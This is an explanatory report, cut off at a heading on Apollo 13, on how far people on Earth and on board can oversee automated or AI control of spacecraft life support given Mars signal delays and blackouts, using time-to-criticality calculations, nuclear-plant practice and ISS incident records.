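# Overseeing AI decisions across a communication delay: life support control on spacecraft

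## Signal delay, life support and the forms of human oversight

A spacecraft's life support system keeps the air, pressure, temperature and water on board fit for the crew. On the International Space Station (ISS), which orbits a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, specialists on the ground monitor the system around the clock and can send it a command almost at once. During a voyage to Mars, ground staff could not respond as quickly, because a radio signal takes minutes to cross the distance. A flight controller who saw cabin pressure falling would be seeing what had happened minutes earlier, and her command to close a valve would take minutes more to arrive. If the valve had to close immediately, an astronaut or onboard software that people had authorised beforehand would have to close it.

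Space agencies have let software act alone on robotic spacecraft for years. On a crewed flight to Mars, though, software may be controlling the crew's air when nobody on Earth can stop it. How much control people can keep in that situation depends first on the radio link.

### How long a signal takes

Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 299,792 kilometres (186,000 miles) per second. The one-way delay, meaning the time a signal takes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft, follows from a single division:

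one-way delay = distance ÷ speed of light

The Moon is on average about 384,400 km away, so a signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach it. The farthest people have been from Earth is 252,756 miles, where the one-way delay is just under 1.4 seconds. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 6*, four astronauts set that record on 6 April 2026 as they flew around the Moon in the Orion capsule.

The distance between Earth and Mars varies from 55.7 to 401 million km, according to the Canadian Space Agency's *Planet Mars in numbers*. At the speed of light, a signal takes 3.1 minutes to cover the shortest distance and 22.3 minutes to cover the longest. (Some tables put the closest approach at 54.6 million km, which shortens the minimum delay by about four seconds.) A question and its answer therefore spend between 6 and 45 minutes in transit, in addition to the time the person answering needs to think.

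Published figures differ from these and from one another. NASA's *Space Communications* gives "about four minutes" at 35 million miles and "around 24 minutes" at 250 million. Dividing those distances by the speed of light stated on the same page gives 3.1 and 22.4 minutes. NASA does not explain the difference, which may just be generous rounding. Elsewhere NASA gives a delay of up to 20 minutes one way, while Wu (2025), in *When Earth is a Pale Blue Dot*, gives more than 20 minutes each way on the Martian surface. Some sources quote the round trip, which doubles the figure.

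Another, better reason for disagreement is that a crew does not experience every delay in the range equally often. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the delay along four possible trajectories that leave Earth in 2039. On all four, it grows from zero to a peak of 21 or 22 minutes between 400 and 500 days into the mission. It stays between roughly 15 and 21 minutes while the crew is at Mars, so the more manageable three-minute delay never occurs during that time. Other trajectories would give other profiles, as Chappell, Chai and Rucker (2023) point out in *Mars Communications Disruption and Delay*.

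Distance explains only part of the communication delay between Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip, and Apollo crews had a delay of about 3 seconds. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) expect 5 to 14 seconds on the planned Artemis surface missions. They attribute the increase to the Deep Space Network, NASA's worldwide set of large antennas for distant spacecraft. The network therefore accounts for several of those seconds, and better equipment could in principle remove some of them, but no equipment can shorten the minutes that light takes to reach Mars.

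The European Space Agency's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* describes how its controllers track both when each event happened at the spacecraft and when news of it reached Earth. The gap between these times means that advice from Earth is based on old information. Suppose the one-way delay is 20 minutes and carbon dioxide in the cabin begins to rise at 12:00. Controllers see the first reading at 12:20. Specialists take 15 minutes to work out what to do, and their instruction, sent at 12:35, reaches the crew at 12:55. By then the reading is 55 minutes old, and controllers will not know whether the instruction helped until 13:15 at the earliest.

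### When there is no link at all

A signal delay makes messages arrive late, but a blackout, when there is no usable radio link, stops them until the link returns. Blackouts on spacecraft have three causes, and the Artemis II crew experienced two of them within a week.

On 6 April 2026 the Moon came between Orion and the antennas on Earth. NASA had planned for a blackout of about 40 minutes, from 6:44 to 7:25 p.m. Eastern time. During the blackout, the capsule made its closest approach to the Moon and, two minutes later, reached its record distance from Earth. Houston therefore could not talk to the crew at all at the farthest point of the voyage, where the signal delay would otherwise have been 1.4 seconds. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) expects such gaps on every mission that operates on or around the far side of the Moon.

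The other blackout came four days later, on the way home. Orion entered the atmosphere at 7:53 p.m. at 35 times the speed of sound, and the heating surrounded the capsule with plasma, an electrically charged gas that blocks radio. According to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 10* (2026), the blackout was expected to last about six minutes, and contact resumed at 8:00.

The Sun causes the longest interruption. About every 26 months, Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of it, an alignment called solar conjunction. Charged particles around the Sun garble signals well before its disk blocks them, so the length of the interruption depends on how close to the Sun a radio band still works. Higher frequencies work closer to the Sun. McBrayer and colleagues put the average interruption at 2.9 days for a link that works until Mars appears within one degree of the Sun, 11.8 days at two degrees and 19.6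 days at three. With a two-degree limit, each of their four missions had one such interruption, lasting about 13 days for crews on long stays at Mars and 20 or 21 days for crews on short stays, who would encounter it on the way home. At the most recent conjunction, NASA expected no contact with any of its Mars missions from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026.

During solar conjunction, engineers can sometimes monitor a spacecraft but not safely send it commands. JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* (2023) describes a two-week pause in November 2023 when engineers sent no commands, because a corrupted one might make a spacecraft do something unexpected. They still expected reports on the health of the spacecraft on all but the two days when Mars was fully behind the Sun.

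Robots cope with this by doing little. The Curiosity rover's team parked it in a safe place before the latest conjunction and had sent it the plan for the whole period a couple of weeks earlier (Thompson, 2025, *Curiosity Blog, Sols 4750-4762*). McBrayer and colleagues observe that a crew can't do the same because its activities have to continue. They looked briefly at a relay satellite placed a sixth of the way round Earth's orbit, from where a signal could pass the Sun at a safe angle. This would prevent the blackout but add about five minutes to the delay each way.

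### What the equipment has to do

Engineers abbreviate life support as ECLSS, for environmental control and life support system. NASA's *Environmental Control & Life Support System (ECLSS)*, a technical brief based on the agency's standard for human spaceflight, lists the conditions that the equipment must maintain.

The brief sets a narrow target range for the partial pressure of inhaled oxygen, 145 to 155 millimetres of mercury. Partial pressure is the part of the total pressure that one gas contributes. Too little or too much oxygen is harmful, and at least 30% of the cabin air must be an inert gas such as nitrogen to protect the lungs and make fire less likely. Total pressure may be anywhere from 34.5 to 103 kilopascals, the upper limit being about sea-level pressure, provided it does not change too fast for the crew's ears and lungs. Carbon dioxide exhaled by the crew must not average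 more than 3 millimetres of mercury over an hour. The cabin should be between 18 and 27 °C with 25% to 75% humidity for health, and within tighter ranges for comfort and good work.

Each person also needs at least 2.5 litres of drinking water a day. Water is too heavy to launch in quantity, so the ISS recycles it and can turn up to 90% of the fluid it captures back into drinking water. Other instruments monitor the air for gases that appear before or during a fire, and for toxic chemicals from leaking equipment, batteries or overheated electronics. Fans are needed because warm air does not rise in weightlessness, and without forced airflow exhaled carbon dioxide can collect around a sleeping astronaut.

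These functions depend on one another, which is the main reason they are harder to control than the list of limits suggests. NASA gives exercise as an example. A crew of seven uses about 5.4 kg of oxygen on a day of rest and 7.6 kg if everyone exercises for two hours, a rise of 40%. The exercise also adds carbon dioxide, heat and sweat, so the equipment that removes carbon dioxide and the equipment that controls temperature and humidity have to work harder at the same time. Nitrogen maintains cabin pressure and also pressurises the water tanks, so a shortage could affect both the air and the water supply. Releasing extra oxygen corrects a low oxygen level but raises the risk of fire. Whoever approves an action on one function, on Earth or in the cabin, therefore has to know the state of several others.

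### The people who watch today

On the ISS, most of that knowledge is held by people on the ground. Parisi and colleagues report that at any given moment more than 80 system experts are monitoring data, looking for anomalies, making plans and following the crew through its procedures. They have live measurements, video and voice, and relay satellites keep the link open almost continuously. Ground controllers have nearly full command of the vehicle. If something goes badly wrong, supplies can be sent up and the crew can return home fairly quickly.

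A Mars crew would have perhaps four to six people, little or no resupply and hardly any chance of turning back. Parisi and colleagues examined incidents from Apollo and the ISS to estimate how long a round-trip delay each could have tolerated. At around 3 seconds, the crew already handles tasks such as piloting. At 5 to 10 seconds, the ground begins to lose track of what the crew is doing. At one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions without asking, and at around 10 minutes, the immediate running of the vehicle probably has to move entirely on board. They call everything above 3 seconds "notional" because no mission has flown with such delays. Even if their thresholds are off by a factor of two, a round-trip delay of 30 to 44 minutes is still well beyond the longest.

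### Four ways to oversee a decision

Human oversight takes several forms, and signal delay affects them very differently. One is approval before an action, where the software proposes and nothing happens until a person agrees. Another is live supervision with override, where the software acts while a person watches and can stop, replace or block the action by command. People can also set limits in advance on what the software may do and under which conditions. They can also afterwards review what it did and change its permissions accordingly.

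NASA has used both prior approval and preset objectives to oversee AI decisions for its Mars rover Perseverance. For the rover's first AI-planned drives, which NASA announced in 2026, a generative AI system on Earth proposed routes, and engineers checked them in a simulated copy of the rover before sending them to Mars, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. The rover's AEGIS software chooses by itself which individual rocks to study, under scientific objectives that the team specified earlier.

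| Form of oversight | People on Earth, one-way delay of 20 minutes | People on Earth, full blackout | Crew on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Only if the decision can wait 40 minutes or more | No | Yes, if there is time to ask |
| Live supervision with override | No | No | Yes, while someone is watching |
| Limits set in advance | Yes | Yes, if they are already on board | Yes |
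| Review afterwards | Yes, on data at least 20 minutes old | Only once contact returns | Yes |

How much oversight remains possible in the first row depends on the time to criticality, which is roughly how long a problem can go unanswered before it does serious harm. There is time to wait for a reply from Earth before replacing a slowly clogging filter, but not before fighting a fire.

Override fails at much shorter delays. NASA's life support brief requires that the crew be able to pause a commanded change in cabin pressure within 1 psi (pound per square inch) of giving the order to pause, to protect their ears and lungs. At the fastest rate the brief allows, 13.5 psi per minute, the pressure changes by 1 psi in about four and a half seconds. An astronaut with a switch in the cabin could act in that time, but a controller on Earth could not, even with a crew on the Moon, where the signal's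 round trip is expected to take at least 5 seconds.

In discussions of Mars, "human oversight" often means oversight from Earth, so the last column is easy to overlook. Distance rules out timely oversight by the 80 specialists, but signal delay doesn't prevent the crew from overseeing the system on board. Whether a handful of people who also sleep, exercise and repair things can do this well is a separate question.

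Earth's oversight depends mostly on limits set in advance. Eurasia Review argues that people should settle the purpose, boundaries and conditions of local action before contact is lost, and inspect the record when it returns. The article also acknowledges that overly narrow permissions make a spacecraft waste opportunities. It covers rovers and capsules but not life support, where narrow permissions could do more harm than a missed chance to study a rock. A rover in doubt can stop and wait for instructions, but, as the article points out, a capsule descending through the atmosphere cannot. A crewed cabin is closer to the capsule. Waiting for Earth to reply is also a choice there, because carbon dioxide keeps rising in the meantime.

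### Automation and AI

Much of the software in question is better described as automation than as AI. In a thermostat, for example, an engineer has set the temperature at which the heater comes on, and anyone who reads that rule can predict what will happen at 17 °C. Large control programs contain thousands of such rules, which can interact in ways their programmers did not foresee, but a reviewer can still trace an action back to the line of code that caused it.

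"AI" is a looser term. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, applies it broadly to systems that perform tasks typically associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning, solving problems and learning from experience. A fault-diagnosis program made only of hand-written rules could qualify. For oversight, it is more useful to distinguish written rules from learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. No written rule states what a learned component will do at 17 °C, so engineers have to find out by testing, and they can test only a sample of the situations it may encounter. This makes it harder to set limits for such software in advance.

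None of the NASA papers and mission accounts cited above describes a crewed spacecraft whose life support was controlled by a learned component. Artemis II relied on established flight-control systems, as Eurasia Review notes, and was not a trial of AI in command. The AI-planned drives on Mars put a rover at risk but no crew, and engineers had time to check every route before sending it to the rover.

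## Which life support decisions can wait for Earth

On the way to Mars, Earth can handle a life support fault only if its instruction arrives and takes effect before the fault does serious harm. Six intervals have to fit into the time available:

detection + one-way delay + diagnosis and decision + one-way delay + execution + time for the action to work < time to criticality

The time to criticality starts at the first sign of a problem and assumes that no human responds. Detection is the time from that first sign until a person or an instrument notices it. Execution is the time it takes to carry out the instruction. The last interval on the left is included because cabin air takes time to clear after a fan is repaired.

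The same sum applies to the crew without the two delays, so the crew is usually faster, but not always. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, Earth is faster if its specialists can diagnose the fault more than 40 minutes sooner than four astronauts could. If even the crew would take too long, either software has to act or engineers have to design the equipment so that the fault develops more slowly.

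Whether a given fault can wait for Earth also changes during the voyage. The longest one-way delay at which Earth is still useful is half of what remains after subtracting the other four intervals from the time to criticality. A blackout adds the wait until contact returns to the left-hand side, and at solar conjunction that wait can be two weeks or more.

### Four measures of dependence on people

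*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, 2018) defines time to criticality as one of four measures of how much a spacecraft depends on people. Mean time between commands is how often people have to send planned commands, respond to known kinds of fault, or confirm something the system did automatically. Mean time between interventions (Badger's word is "interference") is how often people have to take unplanned action, for instance because the spacecraft does not behave as its models predicted. Mean time between telemetry is how often the ground needs data to monitor the system adequately.

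Badger and specialists in each subsystem estimated the present value of every measure, mostly from the ISS, and the value that a Mars mission would need. Their estimates for life support are orders of magnitude. Below, the present value stands before each arrow and the desired value after it:

| Task | Between commands | Between interventions | Between telemetry | Time to criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
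| Atmosphere conditioning | Minutes → days to months | Days → weeks to months | Minutes → weeks to months | Minutes (high oxygen) to months → hours to months |
| Pressure management | Minutes → weeks to months | Days to weeks → weeks to months | Seconds to minutes → weeks to months | Minutes to hours → hours |
| Water management | Hours → weeks to months | Days → weeks to months | Minutes → months | Leak: minutes → hours. Quality: weeks → months |
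| Environmental monitoring | Minutes → days to months | Minutes → weeks to months | Minutes → weeks to months | Depends on the system monitored → hours to months |

The desired values are for an empty spacecraft. In Badger's scenario, the ship that brought the crew to Mars waits in orbit while they work on the surface. During solar conjunction, only the crew could respond to an emergency on the ship, and only when its orbit allowed a radio link. Badger therefore required a time to criticality of several hours or more for every subsystem.

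Allowing several hours to respond to a fault is easier when the ship has no crew. Temperature and humidity can vary more widely. The water recovery system and oxygen supply would be off, and having the oxygen off reduces the risk of fire. Badger states that many faults are less critical without a crew. For an occupied cabin, the present values are a better guide, and by those values some atmosphere, pressure and water faults leave only minutes to respond.

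### When carbon dioxide removal stops

Suppose that four people live in a cabin of 100 cubic metres at 22 °C and that the equipment which removes carbon dioxide fails. The cabin and the response times below are illustrative. NASA puts the output of a crew member who exercises at 1.04 kg of carbon dioxide a day, so four people add 173 grams, or 3.94 moles, every hour. The ideal gas law converts this into pressure:

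pressure rise per hour = moles per hour × gas constant × temperature ÷ volume = 3.94 × 8.314 × 295 ÷ 100 ≈ 97 pascals

That is about 0.7 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) an hour if fans mix the air well. Over the longest round-trip signal delay to Mars, 45 minutes, the partial pressure would rise by only about 0.5 mmHg.

How long the crew has depends on which carbon dioxide level counts as critical. According to NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2023), earlier requirements accepted 3.8 to 7.5 mmHg, and the agency lowered the limit to a one-hour average of 3 mmHg after evidence from flights and research. Workplace limits are much looser. *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1976), from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, recommended at most 1% carbon dioxide (7.6 mmHg at sea-level pressure) over a shift of up to ten hours, with a ceiling of 3% (22.8 mmHg) for ten minutes. The highest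 peak recorded on the ISS is 14.9 mmHg, according to Evans's *Carbon dioxide as a multisystem threat in long duration spaceflight* (2025).

If the cabin starts at 2 mmHg, it reaches these levels after the following times:

| Carbon dioxide (mmHg) | Significance | Time after removal stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Value of NASA's limit, which applies to the one-hour average | 1.4 hours |
| 3.5 | Reports of headaches, poor sleep and blurred vision | 2.1 hours |
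| 4.5 | Reports of fatigue and nausea above this level | 3.5 hours |
| 7.6 | Workplace limit for a shift, 1976 | 7.7 hours |
| 14.9 | Highest recorded peak on the ISS | 18 hours |
| 22.8 | Workplace ceiling for ten minutes, 1976 | 29 hours |

NASA's limit, an hourly average of 3 mmHg, is the strictest of these. In a steady rise, the hourly average equals the reading from half an hour earlier, so it passes the limit after 113 minutes. If detection takes 10 minutes, diagnosis and decision 30, execution 10, and the repair another 20 to take effect, the crew needs 70 minutes in total. With a one-way delay of 20 minutes, Earth needs 110, so its repair would take effect just before the average passes the limit.

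A three-minute margin is easily lost. In the exercise example from NASA's life support brief, each person uses 1.083 kg of oxygen a day. The brief assumes that people exhale 0.85 liters of carbon dioxide for each liter of oxygen they use, which gives 1.27 kg of carbon dioxide a day. Its partial pressure then rises by 0.9 mmHg an hour, which cuts the available time from 113 minutes to 98, and a decision from Earth arrives too late. Evans reports that the ISS typically has 2.3 to 5.3 mmHg of carbon dioxide, so a real cabin might already be over the limit when the equipment fails.

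A decision that came too late by this measure would cause discomfort and poorer work long before it caused death. NASA no longer lists carbon dioxide among its fixed limits for airborne contaminants. It says it instead manages the gas according to the expected decline in crew health and performance. If a mission accepted an afternoon of headaches, it could leave this decision to Earth with more than an hour to spare.

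### When the cabin has a hole

A leak is faster. Give the same cabin a hole of one square centimetre, about 11 mm across, and no supply of gas to make up the loss. Air escapes into a vacuum at the speed of sound. Allowing for the way it expands as it leaves, each square metre of hole would remove about 199 cubic metres of cabin air per second, so this hole removes 20 litres. The outflow weakens as the air thins, and at constant temperature the pressure falls exponentially:

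time = volume ÷ (199 × area of the hole) × ln(starting pressure ÷ final pressure)

Pressure falls from 101 to 70 kilopascals (kPa) in 100 ÷ (199 × 0.0001) × ln(101 ÷ 70) seconds, which is about 1,840 seconds or 31 minutes. When a signal takes 20 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, the round trip takes 40 minutes, so Earth's response would arrive too late even if its specialists decided instantly. If the crew needs 15 minutes for all its steps, it finishes with 16 minutes left. If Earth also needed 15 minutes, it could respond in time only if the one-way delay were below 8 minutes.

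The 70 kPa figure is a choice, based roughly on the air pressure at an altitude of 3,000 metres, where most people can still work. Total pressure would stay above NASA's permitted minimum of 34.5 kPa for about 90 minutes, but if the cabin holds ordinary air, the partial pressure of inhaled oxygen would drop below NASA's target range after about two minutes. It would be about 100 mmHg when the cabin reached 70 kPa and 44 mmHg, less than a third of the target, at 34.5 kPa. The permitted minimum is safe only if the air is much richer in oxygen.

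If the critical point were 50 kPa, the crew would have 59 minutes. Earth's instruction could then take effect in time, after 55 minutes, but the crew would have to carry it out in air as thin as at 5,500 metres. The formula also assumes that the hole does not resist the airflow. If a ragged edge let through only 60% as much air, the pressure would take 51 minutes to reach 70 kPa, which would still leave Earth too little time for the other steps. The size of the hole makes far more difference. With a hole a tenth of the area, 3.6 mm across, the pressure would take five hours to fall to 70 kPa, giving Earth ample time to help find the leak.

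### Fire and toxic gas

No comparable formula covers fire, because the rate depends on what is burning, how much oxygen reaches it and where the smoke goes. NASA requires instruments to warn of combustion products and toxic releases early enough for the crew to act, but the life support brief does not specify how many minutes that is. The ISS equipment it describes is for people on board: laser smoke detectors, two portable extinguishers in each module, and breathing masks.

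Earth can help the crew recover from a fire. During and after a fire, the ISS takes several contaminant readings an hour, so the crew and the ground can see whether levels are approaching the point at which the crew must put on masks. On the way to Mars, a specialist 20 minutes away by radio could not decide when the masks should go on. As long as the masks keep supplying oxygen, though, she could advise on how to clean the air and when it is safe to take them off. Similarly, stopping a toxic leak and protecting the crew cannot wait for Earth, but identifying an unfamiliar chemical from its readings often can.

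### How design buys time

Time to criticality depends partly on the spacecraft's design, so engineers can lengthen it. Badger recommends doing this with simpler connections between subsystems and automatic functions that contain a fault. For instance, a power system could disconnect less important equipment when its batteries run low.

A larger volume of air is the simplest way to gain time. In a cabin of 200 cubic metres, carbon dioxide rises half as fast and the one-centimetre hole takes 61 minutes to bring the pressure to 70 kPa. The benefit disappears if closed hatches or stopped fans prevent the air from mixing.

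Stored gas also helps, but it adds mass. Holding the damaged cabin at full pressure would take 1.4 kg of air a minute, or about 64 kg over the 45 minutes that a message to Earth and its reply can take at most. The whole cabin contains only 119 kg of air. Replacing just the oxygen would take about 15 kg over the same period, but the oxygen share of the remaining air would rise from 21% to about 31%, and a fire would start more easily. A spacesuit's emergency supply lasts 30 to 90 minutes, according to NASA, so it may run out before an answer arrives from Earth.

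Isolation valves and hatches can stop the loss by sealing off the damaged part, but this leaves the crew with less air. If the sealed part is half the cabin and contains the carbon dioxide removal equipment, carbon dioxide in the other half rises by 1.4 mmHg an hour, twice the original rate.

The time gained from a spare unit depends on whether it is already running. If two carbon dioxide removers share the work and each can handle the full load, the crew faces no deadline when one fails. If the remaining unit can remove only half the crew's output, the rise in carbon dioxide slows to about 0.4 mmHg an hour. A spare in a locker doesn't help until someone has installed it. Badger writes that redundancy already in place may be less complex than a common stock of spares but may weigh more.

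### How nuclear plants decide when to count on people

Nuclear engineers have used a similar sum for decades, without the signal delay. A plant's safety analysis "credits" a manual action if it relies on operators to perform it. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) sets the time requirements for crediting an action. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, an earlier edition, from 1984, used simple timing rules to decide at the design stage whether operators or an automatic system could start a safety system. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants validate and track the times.

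The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies the same principle. Under its guidance (NRC, 2016), an analysis must show that the time available exceeds the time required and that operators can act correctly and reliably in the time available. The applicant breaks the action into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimates how long each takes. It then adds a margin, which may equal the longest time needed to recover from any single credible mistake. Every operating crew must demonstrate the action in a simulator. If the margin is below 30 minutes, the NRC looks more closely and expects the estimate to be checked early on by at least two methods. If people cannot perform the action successfully, the applicant should consider automation.

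People may be able to perform an action, but not dependably. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, which concerns fires in nuclear plants, classes an action that succeeds in one attempt out of three as feasible but not reliable. An action is reliable if different crews can repeat it, with a high success rate, under somewhat different conditions. The margin has to cover what a demonstration leaves out, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or an operator who works badly in a mask.

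By this standard, Earth's response to the failed carbon dioxide equipment would be feasible but hardly reliable, because its margin is only three minutes. The crew's response has a margin of 43 minutes. The hole leaves only 31 minutes, so almost any human response to it would leave a margin of less than 30 minutes. Responding to the hole would be an obvious candidate for automation unless tests with real crews, including crews just woken from sleep, went very well.

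However, the nuclear record does not show that a short deadline always requires automation. NRC's *Item B-17* describes an inquiry, begun in 1978, into whether plants should automate more of their operators' safety actions. The staff assumed that practised operators under high stress fail about once in 100 demands and automatic safety controls once in 10,000. The NRC still closed the inquiry in 2000 without new requirements, after concluding that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant risk examinations had addressed the concern. The staff called the uncertainties in its analysis very large. The assumed failure rates also concerned simple protective controls, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a learned component on a spacecraft would fail.

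### Where the timing test can mislead

An engineer can calculate a time to criticality only for a fault that someone has anticipated. For an unexpected fault, the time needed for diagnosis is also unknown. Measuring the symptom before finding the cause partly solves this problem. In the example of the hole, the pressure at first falls by 1.2 kPa a minute, and dividing the remaining 31 kPa by that rate gives 26 minutes. That estimate errs on the safe side if the hole stays the same size, but it is too long if a crack is widening. Someone can also know the deadline without knowing which valve to close. Safing, which shuts down or reduces a function to protect more critical ones, can sometimes gain time before anyone understands the fault.

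Faults that affect one another are harder still, because their combined deadline can be shorter than the deadline for either fault alone. The National Academies note that extinguishers on the American segment of the ISS release carbon dioxide. In the 100 cubic metre cabin, each kilogram released raises the partial pressure of carbon dioxide by 4.2 mmHg, as much as the crew's breathing adds in nearly six hours with no removal. If the crew puts out a fire while the removal equipment is off, they therefore lose most of the hours in the table above. Badger describes a less visible case, in which failed electronics produce a false sensor signal that triggers an unnecessary emergency response. The time to criticality then becomes artificially short because the subsystems do not coordinate.

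Late detection can use up the time available to respond before anyone starts. If the first warning of failed carbon dioxide removal is an alarm at 3 mmHg, it comes 83 minutes after the failure, instead of the 10 assumed earlier. The total response time from Earth grows to just over three hours, by which time the cabin is at 4.2 mmHg. A sensor on the equipment could detect a stopped fan within seconds. If the alarm has to depend on a level, designers can choose one that leaves enough time to act. The NRC describes a reactor whose operators had to perform more than ten manual actions once a water tank ran low. Its designers set the low-level alarm to give the operators time for those actions.

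Fixed sensors can also miss local changes in carbon dioxide, as *In-Flight Carbon Dioxide Exposures and Related Symptoms* (Law, Watkins and Alexander, 2010) points out. An astronaut working behind a panel, where NASA warns that there may be no ventilation, could have a headache while the cabin reading is normal. The calculation above assumes well-mixed air, so it would overestimate how much time she has.

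Even the crew's advantage over Earth depends on where faults are detected. On the ISS, according to Badger, all sensor data goes to the ground, where nearly all the analysis happens. If a Mars mission kept that arrangement, and only an analyst could recognise a slow fault, the data would have to reach Earth and a warning come back before the crew could begin to decide what to do. The crew's response time would then include both delays.

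## What mission records and delay experiments show

Comparing response times shows who could deal with a given fault in time, but not how often such faults occur or how well a crew copes without help from Earth. Flight records give a fairly good idea of how often faults occur, at least near Earth. The evidence on how crews cope is much more limited, and most of it comes from experiments on the ground.

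### How often crews have needed urgent help

Failures on the ISS that experts in mission control had to diagnose urgently have occurred 1.7 times a year on average, and three to four times a year while the station was new, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. On ten of the eleven crewed Apollo missions, the crew relied heavily on ground experts to deal with a significant anomaly as it happened.

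An anomaly is anything that departs from what engineers expect, and most are minor. The Apollo mission reports list 362 anomalies, about 33 per mission. In slides from 2022, Buckland and colleagues class 35 of them as significant, including problems that a specialist judged to need urgent diagnosis and incidents that the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center had already singled out. That is about three per mission, and every Apollo mission lasted less than two weeks.

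The ISS counts come from a NASA database of "items for investigation". *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture* (Gore, Vera and colleagues, 2021) reports 67 high-priority items from 2002 to 2019, meaning events that could have led to the loss of the crew or the mission. Of these, 35 were malfunctions in the vehicle's own systems. *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations* (Panontin, Parisi and colleagues) lists those systems as thermal control, electrical power, life support, guidance and navigation, and structures, so life support accounts for only some of the 35.

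Wu gives slightly different numbers, 68 high-priority items and 33 vehicle incidents. The 33 are incidents that required urgent diagnosis, whereas the 35 are all the vehicle malfunctions among the high-priority items, so they need not match. The 68th item may be more recent.

The definition of "urgent" makes a bigger difference to the rate. Gore and colleagues report that only 18 of the 35 malfunctions required an urgent response, or one a year. They also quote the rate of 1.7 a year, which matches Wu's 33 incidents over about 19 years. The higher rate probably includes failures that experts had to start diagnosing promptly but that left some time to act.

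A crew on a three-year mission to Mars should expect three such incidents at a rate of one a year, or about five at 1.7 a year. If the new spacecraft failed as often as the ISS did in its early years, there would be nine to twelve. If incidents occur independently, the probability of having none in three years is e⁻³, or 5%, at one a year and 0.6% at 1.7 a year.

Alarms are much more frequent than incidents that need urgent diagnosis. The ISS has had 660 "class 2" alarms, which require immediate action by the crew or the ground to prevent injury, death or damage to the station. Wu puts the average at 29 a year, or about 87 in three years. That is 17 alarms for every urgent incident, although a single failure can set off many alarms.

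These rates could be higher or lower on a Mars spacecraft. It would probably be smaller than the ISS, with less equipment to fail, but it would also be new, and the ISS was close to help when it had its early problems. The ISS rate also leaves out spacewalks, which Gore and colleagues say would raise it greatly. Good design prevents some anomalies, as Buckland and colleagues point out, but added complexity causes others. With thirty-three incidents, the ISS average has a standard error of about 17%, so most of the uncertainty comes from applying it to another vehicle.

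### The cooling loop failure of 2013

Parisi and colleagues describe a 2013 ISS incident that shows how much work an urgent diagnosis can involve. Two loops carry heat away from the station's equipment. The pump that circulates fluid through one of them, Cooling Loop A, shut down automatically because the fluid was too cold. The other loop could not fully replace Loop A, so critical systems were in danger of overheating.

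A flight controller immediately began the procedure for restarting the loop. Other controllers worked out which systems they could safely switch off and which needed backup cooling, while the crew carried on with its normal work. Half an hour later, the loop was still colder than it should have been, even though controllers had restarted it and commanded its flow control valve to bypass the cooling completely. They began troubleshooting the valve, and engineers searched historical and manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. At the end of its working day, the crew helped switch systems off. Operators and engineers worked on the problem around the clock, in four shifts, for 12 days. Replacing the pump module eventually required a spacewalk.

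The automatic shutdown is an example of safing. It protected the loop but left the station short of cooling, and people still had to find out why the fluid was cold.

Parisi and colleagues then projected how the first two hours of the same failure would unfold on the way to Mars, with four people on board and a one-way delay of 20 minutes. The crew would have to sort through about 30 alarms and start the restart procedure at once. One astronaut would carry out the steps while another checked them, as in mission control. The other two would decide which systems to switch off or move to backup cooling. When the loop kept getting colder, the crew would have to test the valve. They would also have to keep Earth informed throughout. Controllers would not risk sending commands, because they would not know the vehicle's current state.

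Controllers would see everything 20 minutes late. If they again took half an hour to notice that the restart had not worked, they would notice 50 minutes after the shutdown, and their advice about the valve would reach the crew 70 minutes after it. Parisi and colleagues expect the work to overwhelm a small crew. But their projection is a reconstruction on paper, and they recommend simulating this kind of failure with a Mars-like delay.

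The delay would affect later stages of the response less. When a dangerous failure on the ISS has no obvious cause, up to about 40 people respond immediately, according to Gore and colleagues, but an additional group, Team Four, takes three to four hours to assemble. For work that starts hours after the failure, a 40-minute round-trip delay is an inconvenience. A Mars crew would have to get through the first few hours largely alone, but specialists on Earth could help with the rest of the 12 days. They could not send a new pump, so the repair would depend on the spares on board.

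The cooling loop failure resembles the kind that McTigue, Panontin and colleagues consider hardest for a crew to handle alone (*Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*). In such failures, nobody understands the cause at first, sensor readings may be wrong or incomplete, and the crew has to devise a remedy under time pressure rather than follow a prepared response, as it would for a fire.

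Specialist knowledge matters here as much as the number of people. The experts who support the ISS have about 660 years of combined console experience. Buckland and colleagues estimate that four astronauts would have a combined 91 years of relevant work experience, but life support is one of about 20 subjects in their training.

McTigue and colleagues describe a training exercise in which trainee flight controllers lacked that knowledge and got into trouble even with no signal delay. The trainees lost a computer that transmitted sensor data from a cooling loop in the station's laboratory. They put off rebooting it, not realising that they could no longer detect a toxic atmosphere. The instructors then simulated an ammonia leak. The trainees could not tell which loop was leaking and had to vent both. In a real leak, this would have damaged the station irreversibly and probably not saved the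 crew. The instructors had deliberately made the exercise extreme, with several failures in quick succession.

NASA researchers have become somewhat more open to the idea that software could do such diagnosis. In 2021, Gore and colleagues wrote that AI could help people solve these problems but could not solve them itself. In 2025, Wu listed building systems that can solve novel, unanticipated problems as a major remaining challenge, which at least treats such systems as possible.

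### What a few seconds would have changed on Apollo 13

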